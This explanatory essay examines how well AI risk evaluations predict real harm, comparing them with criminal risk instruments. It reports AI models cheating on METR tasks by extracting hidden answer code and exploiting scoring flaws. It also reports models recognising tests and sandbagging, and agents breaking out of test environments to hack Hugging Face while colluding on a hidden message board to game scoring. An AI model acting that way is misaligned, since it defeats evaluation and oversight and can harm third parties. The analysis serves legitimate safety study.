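METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. On one task, it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

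| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, solving six honestly, cheating on eight and failing six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those attempts. The same attempts would give a time horizon below 16 hours, above 16 hours or exactly 16 hours, respectively.

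Dropping cases is safe only if they are typical, as with the detained defendants in the Pennsylvania bail study. METR found that discarding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of its most informative long tasks. This helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is suitable for measuring how much honest work a model will deliver. It can underestimate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success can overestimate the model's ability, because an answer obtained by cheating is no evidence of the skill the task was meant to test.

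METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in what models can do. That conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon test contributed little to it. The evaluation was also only partly independent, because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

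Cheating may be a smaller problem with some later models, but testers still can't ignore it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports on December 2026 tests by Gray Swan, a company that tracks AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, but the rate was 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

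Readers can rarely tell how much a published score depends on such choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

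### What a model can do and what will happen

Developers can reply that a capability test measures what a model can do, which is easier to establish than what people will do with it. On this view, the test shouldn't be criticised for failing to predict attacks, because it isn't a forecast.

The reply holds when a model succeeds. If it breaks into a well-defended system under fair conditions, it has that ability, and nobody has to guess at attackers' motives to say so. It also holds when a model clearly lacks a skill that an attack requires. The expected extra harm from a model is roughly

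$$\text{attempts} \times (\text{success rate with the model} - \text{success rate without it}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

If the model makes no difference to the success rate, the result is zero however many people try.

Failure on a test is weaker evidence than success. If a model fails 20 attempts out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% by the usual 95% confidence limit. If the true rate were 5%, the model would have a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts, but an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker may also have better tools than the tester, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. As models improve, there are fewer dangerous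 tasks that they plainly can't do, so it becomes harder to get reassurance from their failures.

Once a model makes attacks more likely to succeed, the expected harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the model's capability. Suppose the model raises an attack's chance of success from 1% to 3%. With one attempt a year, that means one extra success every 50 years on average, and with 100 attempts a year, it means two extra successes a year. No test of the model can show which attempt rate is closer to the real one.

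The reply also applies better to the tests than to the conclusions companies draw from them. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic calls the risk of catastrophic harm from the model pursuing the wrong goals "low". This is a prediction, and it depends on how the model tends to behave and how well the safeguards work, as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic could make it easier to check by saying how low the risk is and over what period.

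## Comparing test results with how language models behave in use

A researcher can validate the tests of a language model by writing down predictions before release, then measuring what the model does afterwards or what people do with it. Bengio and colleagues write that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be, a problem they call an "evaluation gap".

In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer. This made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but hardly changed their benchmark scores. In another study, experienced programmers took longer over complex tasks when they used AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. A third study, of more than 300,000 medical conversations, found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

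More realistic questions don't necessarily solve the problem. Kempermann and colleagues found that advice looked less safe once a grader knew who had asked for it. They then added up to five personal facts to each question, as a real user might, but this did not fully close the gap in safety ratings.

These examples show that a good test score can mislead, but not how often this happens. Researchers can validate a sentencing tool on thousands of people, but a developer releases only a few models a year. The best evidence therefore comes from studies in which researchers make many forecasts about one model or carefully test one important forecast.

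### A laboratory trial with novices

By 2025, leading models outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners do physical laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

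The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Before the results came in, experts and experienced forecasters predicted how many would.

| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77 | 76 |
| Forecast to complete the core sequence | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture, one of the three tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

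The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The forecast that 27% of people with language models would succeed was clearly too high, since four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. But the forecasters also expected language models to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a factor of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. They may or may not have overestimated how much a model would help.

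Some results suggest that the models did help. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the language model group. An analysis that pooled the trial's five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

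The trial is a good reason not to assume that a model that outscores experts on written tests will enable most beginners to do the work. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But the trial did not compare models with low and high written scores, so it can't show whether models with higher scores help beginners more. The models tested also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

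### Forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published something closer to a validation study. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the counts to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in use. After the new model came out, the same grader checked about 700,000 real conversations to test the forecast.

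These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
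| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The worst, for the calculator trick, was too low by a factor of 21. The forecasts add up to 1,222 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rates to 1,444, an expected-to-observed ratio of 0.85. These forecasts understated the risk of misbehaviour, whereas Static-99 overstated the risk of reoffending. Understating the risk is the more dangerous mistake when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

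Most of the large errors seem to have a technical cause. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations, the rates still differed from those in use, so the replay software must have differed from the real ChatGPT. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect replay. They say they have since fixed the software, but only forecasts for later models can show how much that helps.

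OpenAI's usual tests include hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These are useful for finding failures, but not for estimating how common they are. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content for 5.7% of the relevant hard prompts, compared with 0.039% of replies in use. The researchers forecast real rates from such results by fitting a line to earlier models' test scores and real rates. For help with non-violent crime, failures on the hard prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, so the forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, close to the 12.0 predicted by the simulation.

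Williams and colleagues also checked whether each method correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the hard prompts 7 times (54%). In three of those cases, no model had failed any of the hard prompts on extremism, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

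The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, and those were not significantly better than the hard-prompt forecasts (*p* = 0.13). After the release, they improved the method and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The new forecasts were significantly better (*p* = 0.006), but the advantage shrank when the researchers corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts (*p* = 0.047). They had seen the outcomes by then, so they advise against treating the final result as confirmation.

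### A forecast that needs no tests

A much simpler forecast is that a new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, this forecast was about as accurate overall as the simulation. It was within a factor of two for 13 of the 20 behaviours, compared with 15 for the simulation, and its expected-to-observed ratio was 0.83, compared with 0.85.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across three releases. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will get a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, and the previous model's rates have a correlation of 0.87. Similarly, a formula with two items predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did.

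The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates had changed. The rates of eleven behaviours rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and for eight of these the simulation gave a closer forecast than assuming no change. It did so for only three of the other nine. Developers can't know in advance which behaviours will change, but the main reason to run a test is to get warning of a change. Misreporting of tool results, for example, more than tripled, which a forecast of no change would have missed.

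Even a perfect forecast in this study would not establish how often harmful replies occur, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If it missed a third of harmful replies each time, the two figures could still match. Validating a risk assessment tool against arrests has the same problem. The study also counts bad replies rather than any harm that followed, and it excludes business customers, coding tools and conversations with attached files. All the researchers work at OpenAI.

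Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. About 64% of the time, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than chance, but it would often mislead someone choosing between two models.

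### When a model recognises a test

A forecast based on tests assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of tests and real conversations, and asked it which were which. They also searched the reasoning the model had written while working for signs that it suspected it was being tested. In the table, "alignment tests" are tests of whether a model schemes or cheats.

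| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classified the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model wrote that it was undergoing a test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about how someone would check or grade it | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The model usually relied on obvious clues, such as a question phrased like one in an exam. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations, which strongly supports testing with real messages.

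To see what recognition can do to a result, let *r* be the share of test tasks that the model recognises, *a* its rate of misbehaviour on those tasks, and *b* its rate on the others. The test measures

$$ra + (1-r)b$$

If the model rarely suspects a test in normal use, its rate of misbehaviour there is close to *b*. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the test tasks, the tester will measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises all of them, the tester will see no misbehaviour, whatever the value of *b*.

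Nobody knows how much this affects real tests. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while working, and if it does, it may behave no differently. Williams and colleagues found that suspicion affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations, but they relied on another language model to judge this from the written reasoning. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it, in which case the second row of the table would be too low.

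Recognising that it is being tested can also affect how a model performs on tests of ability. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse on a test than they could have, which is known as sandbagging. A tester would then underestimate what the model can do, as well as how often it misbehaves.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even if a model never recognises a test, serious failures may be too rare to show up. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

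$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model doesn't fail in any of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%. If people then use the model 100 million times, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
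|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 700,000 | 0.0004% | About 430 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 10 |

A test of 3,000 trials with no failures does not justify claiming that failures will be rarer than 1 in 1,000, though the true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times, but the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. The second assumption fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the model in the earlier example recognised 98.9% of tests and never failed those, its true failure rate of 2% would appear as 0.022%, and the developer would have about an even chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials.

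The limit is much higher under realistic assumptions, as the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations shows. The researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations and set the limit at about 0.003%, nearly seven times the figure in the table. Their limit was higher because they assumed they would detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 2,900 cases. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million of them.

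Testers can get a tighter limit on the failure rate by concentrating on risky situations and then adjusting for how often those situations occur in use. Suppose 1% of conversations are about hacking, and a certain failure can happen only in those. If 3,000 trials drawn from that 1% produce no failures, the limit is 0.1% of hacking conversations, or 0.001% of all conversations. This limit holds only if testers are right about where the failure can happen. Williams and colleagues point out that a model with new abilities may fail in situations that never came up in old conversations.

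### The Hugging Face incident

During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was an unreleased research model, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a technical report in August.

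OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at its offices. Greenblatt's separate summary (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

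Whether the July incident proved earlier assessments wrong depends on what they predicted. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The incident was serious, but it doesn't appear to meet that definition. Bengio and colleagues also reported that most experts thought AI could not carry out projects lasting several days on its own. That statement described systems available in 2025 rather than forecasting later ones, and a large group of agents working together differs from one working alone. Still, anyone relying on that statement in July would have underestimated what OpenAI's agents could do.

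Two other warnings look better in hindsight, but neither counts as a successful forecast because neither came with a probability or a date. Bengio and colleagues had warned that models were increasingly finding loopholes in tests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that if a tester lets an unreleased model act on live systems, the test itself could cause the harm it is meant to predict. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about what had surprised her, but nobody can score expectations she had not written down beforehand.

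OpenAI's technical report claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but it concerns a single case the company already knew about. To judge the safeguards, a reader would need to know how many other attacks they catch and how often they raise false alarms.

Earlier behaviour may have been a better predictor than any test score. The news site CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. However, warning signs are easy to pick out after the event. If 50 such signs appeared in a year and only one came before a serious breach, the positive predictive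 value would be 2%. Even that could justify pausing a test, which is a far less serious step than locking someone up.

The outside investigation can't establish how clear the signs were. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so the account of the preceding two months comes from the company.

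## Making decisions about language models when risk estimates are weak

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how much harm it will do. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which rules made too early may not work and may be hard to undo, while waiting for conclusive data could leave people exposed to serious harm.

The record of risk instruments suggests a simple argument for distrusting language model assessments.

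1. Risk instruments predict only moderately well, although researchers have tested them on thousands of recorded outcomes.
2. Language model assessments have few recorded outcomes behind them, and developers replace the models every few months.
3. The less anyone has tested a forecast against outcomes, the less confidence it deserves.
4. Language model assessments therefore deserve less confidence than risk instruments.

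### How far the comparison holds

Risk instruments predict only moderately well, but a shortage of data probably isn't the main reason, since very short formulas did about as well as complex ones. Having thousands of outcomes mainly helps researchers measure how often the predictions are wrong.

Many language model assessments lack such a measurement. A probation service can look up how often people with a given LSI-R score reoffend, but there is no comparable record of how often a developer is wrong when it calls the risk of catastrophe "low". The lack of a record is a good reason to have less confidence in the developer's verdict, though it doesn't show that the verdict is less accurate.

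Outcomes are scarcer for some harms than for others. OpenAI checked its forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour against about 700,000 conversations, more than the number of people in all 36 sentencing studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed. A large developer can therefore count plenty of outcomes for common misbehaviour. It has none for an attack with a new kind of biological weapon, so the argument about scarce outcomes applies in full to that risk.

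Evidence about older models becomes less useful when a new model is released, but it still has some value. For most of the behaviours OpenAI counted, the previous model's rate predicted GPT-5.4's fairly well, though some rates changed sharply.

### Running the same model again

Testers can give 1,000 copies of a language model the same task from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a defendant. If 20 of the copies do something harmful, the rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. This measures how that particular model behaves on that task, whereas a defendant's score comes from other people's records.

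The tester can then add a safeguard and repeat the 1,000 runs. If only two copies now misbehave, the safeguard has prevented about 18 cases in 1,000. A court can't make this comparison for one defendant.

However, reruns give no information about the people who will use the model, such as how many would try to attack a power grid with it or how hard they would try. Reruns also repeat any fault in the test, such as clues that let the model detect that it is being tested.

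### What a wrong decision costs

The argument from risk instruments is about confidence, but the confidence a decision requires depends on what a mistake would cost. A false alarm about a defendant can put someone in jail for months. A false alarm about a language model costs the developer revenue and leaves users waiting for the product. If acting on a warning would prevent the harm, it is worth acting when the risk *p* satisfies

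$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Here *C*_FP is the harm from a false alarm and *C*_FN the harm from missing a real danger. If missing the danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9%; if it is 100 times as bad, about 1%. A forecast too rough to justify jailing someone could therefore justify delaying a product for a month. The delay still does harm, especially if the model would have helped doctors or scientists.

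A test that provides only weak evidence that a model is dangerous also provides only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a test flags 60% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, and an expert initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A flag should raise that estimate to 18%, and a pass should lower it to 6%. A company that dismisses a flag because the test is poor can't use a pass on the same test as proof that its model is safe.

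### Where probabilities of catastrophe come from

Using a threshold like this requires an estimate of the risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, considers three sources for such estimates: past frequencies, models of how the event would happen, and expert judgement. It argues that none of them gives a usable probability of human extinction from AI.

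Insurers use past frequencies to estimate the risk of a car accident, and choosing different past data might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons gives any information about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

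A model of causes works better for asteroids than for AI. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics to roughly estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the unknowns include future technology and how governments respond, and there are no laws comparable to those of physics for predicting either.

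People can still break an AI risk into steps and guess the chance of each. For example, an invented estimate of the chance that a group uses a certain model in a $10 billion cyberattack this year might assume a 10% chance that a capable group tries, a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail to stop it, and a 10% chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three, so that 3.3%, 10% and 30% are equally likely for each step, there are 27 combinations.

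| Risk of the attack | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 0.0037% | 1 |
| 0.011% | 3 |
| 0.033% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.3% | 6 |
| 0.9% | 3 |
| 2.7% | 1 |

The true risk could be 27 times higher or lower than the central estimate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, they often partly cancel out, and 19 of the 27 possible combinations of errors give a risk within a factor of three of that estimate. But someone who overrates AI's abilities may overestimate both the chance that a group tries and the chance that it succeeds. If all three errors were always the same, the risk could only be 0.0037%, 0.1% or 2.7%, each equally likely.

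The average is also a misleading summary. With independent errors it is 0.3%, three times the middle value, and about two-thirds of it comes from the four highest combinations. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates uses a longer chain of steps to estimate a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole range of results because averages mislead when the uncertainty is so wide. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version posted on a forum, disagreed about whether to combine the estimates with a geometric mean, which averages their logarithms. In the table, the geometric mean is 0.1%.

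Sometimes the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. Suppose a safeguard would completely prevent the $10 billion attack. It is worth buying in every row of the table if it costs less than $370,000, and in none if it costs more than $270 million. At $20 million, it is worth buying only if the risk is above 0.2%, which is true of the average but not the middle value. A company that wants to minimise its expected losses should use the average, because a small chance of a very large loss still counts. A researcher commenting on Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends working out such thresholds before estimating any probability, since the estimate matters only where it could change a decision.

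### Asking experts

Forecasters can also give a probability without explaining how they reached it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people picked for their forecasting skill) answered questions about threats to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the tournament's estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
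|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants argued for months and had a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly speculation rather than calculations.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions, which might otherwise show whom to trust, can't reveal exaggerated estimates of rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the second forecaster was worse under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

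The problem is easier than those figures suggest, because the two people in the example forecast different events, and luck hides the small difference between them. If both forecast the same events, a similar calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000. A more direct check is to count how many of 300 unrelated events happen when someone gave each a 1% chance. If 1% was right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will.

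Researchers can therefore detect exaggerated estimates if they have a few hundred comparable events. They have no comparable events for extinction from AI, and someone who forecasts rare political events well may not forecast this one well. This lack of comparable events is a much better argument than the one about the trillion forecasts.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, for example on models that anyone can download. They don't object to people making the forecasts. They think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, and that a number without a method behind it doesn't make the belief less controversial. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join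 the groups that make the forecasts. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that "negligible" is also a probability estimate, only a vaguer one. When two people agree that a risk is "low", one may mean 5% and the other 0.001%, and giving numbers would reveal the disagreement.

Aryeh Englander made a stronger objection in a comment on the blog, then called AI Snake Oil. The essay also asserts that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how anyone can be confident about this if nobody can estimate that risk. He would accept policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also help if it is high.

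This objection seems right. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. It is also little help when either choice could do harm, as when a government must choose between delaying a useful model and allowing a possibly dangerous one.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they can be useful to policymakers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

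A reader's comment under the post makes the jump look smaller. The test had only 15 problems at this level, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A score of 14% would have meant solving about two. The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how much AI had improved.

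The tournament provides a broader test, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while specialists had given 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap green hydrogen, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

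Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Combining the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat extending the trend. There was almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so their accuracy doesn't help us decide whose fears about AI to believe.

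Forecasters who expected fast progress did better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
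| Score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Chance that OpenAI raises its biological and related risk level to "High" | 30% | It did |

The forecast in the last row was about a company's decision. Epoch AI concludes from that row that forecasters underestimated how much models help non-experts create such threats. This treats the decision as a measure of danger, which is like treating arrests as a measure of crime, particularly since OpenAI first made the decision without definitive evidence.

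### Acting before the evidence is clear

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use websites and other software to carry out tasks. The company's threshold for a High rating was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the report on its tests, states that the company lacked definitive evidence of this but would treat the system as High as a precaution. The rating triggered extra safeguards, which according to Fortune (2025) included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. Fortune quotes an OpenAI staff member who said that releasing the system without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". The company later took the same precaution with another model, as OpenAI's *GPT-5* explains.

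*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises this approach as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the system performed much like o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tests of dangerous abilities. But OpenAI changed its argument for release. It had previously argued that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, and now argued that its safeguards would stop people from using those capabilities.

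The new argument is easier to check because testers can count how many of 1,000 dangerous requests get past the safeguards, whereas it would be unethical to count how many novices build a weapon with the model's help. Testers can also count how many harmless questions from biology students the model refuses, which is part of the harm done by false alarms.

Later evidence hasn't settled whether the precaution was necessary, because the trial with laboratory novices was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit from the models. The decision seems reasonable anyway, because OpenAI could still release the product and the potential harm was very large. This reasoning is less persuasive for a precaution that would keep a model off the market for years. A company that labelled every new model High would also learn nothing from the label, like a judge using an instrument that flagged every defendant.

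### Fixed limits and staged release

A fixed limit avoids some of this judgement. Illinois, for example, regulates models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers can measure computing power before they test the model, and two inspectors should get roughly the same answer, so the rule is reliable in the strict sense. Its validity is more doubtful, because it excludes dangerous models trained with slightly less computing power and covers harmless ones trained with slightly more.

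A fixed limit also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that only a handful of models exceed the limit today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If only five covered models were dangerous in each of those years, the dangerous share would fall from 17% to 2.5%. A share that low might be acceptable for a rule that requires paperwork, but not for one that bans models.

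Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a serious failure occurs once per 100,000 uses. A first stage of 300,000 uses would produce about three failures, with a 95% chance of at least one. Releasing the model immediately for 100 million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The method relies on somebody noticing the failures. It works poorly against attackers who spend months preparing or who aren't in the first group, and a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

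### Audits and legal duties

Illinois also requires outside checks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed the computing limit. From January 2028 they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The company must publish the auditor's report, with some redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

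Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their procedures work as intended.

However, the auditor checks compliance, while the company sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own tests. This is like checking that probation officers added up the LSI-R points correctly, but not whether people with high scores reoffend. Such an audit could catch scoring mistakes like those in PATTERN, but a company could pass it with a test that measures the wrong thing.

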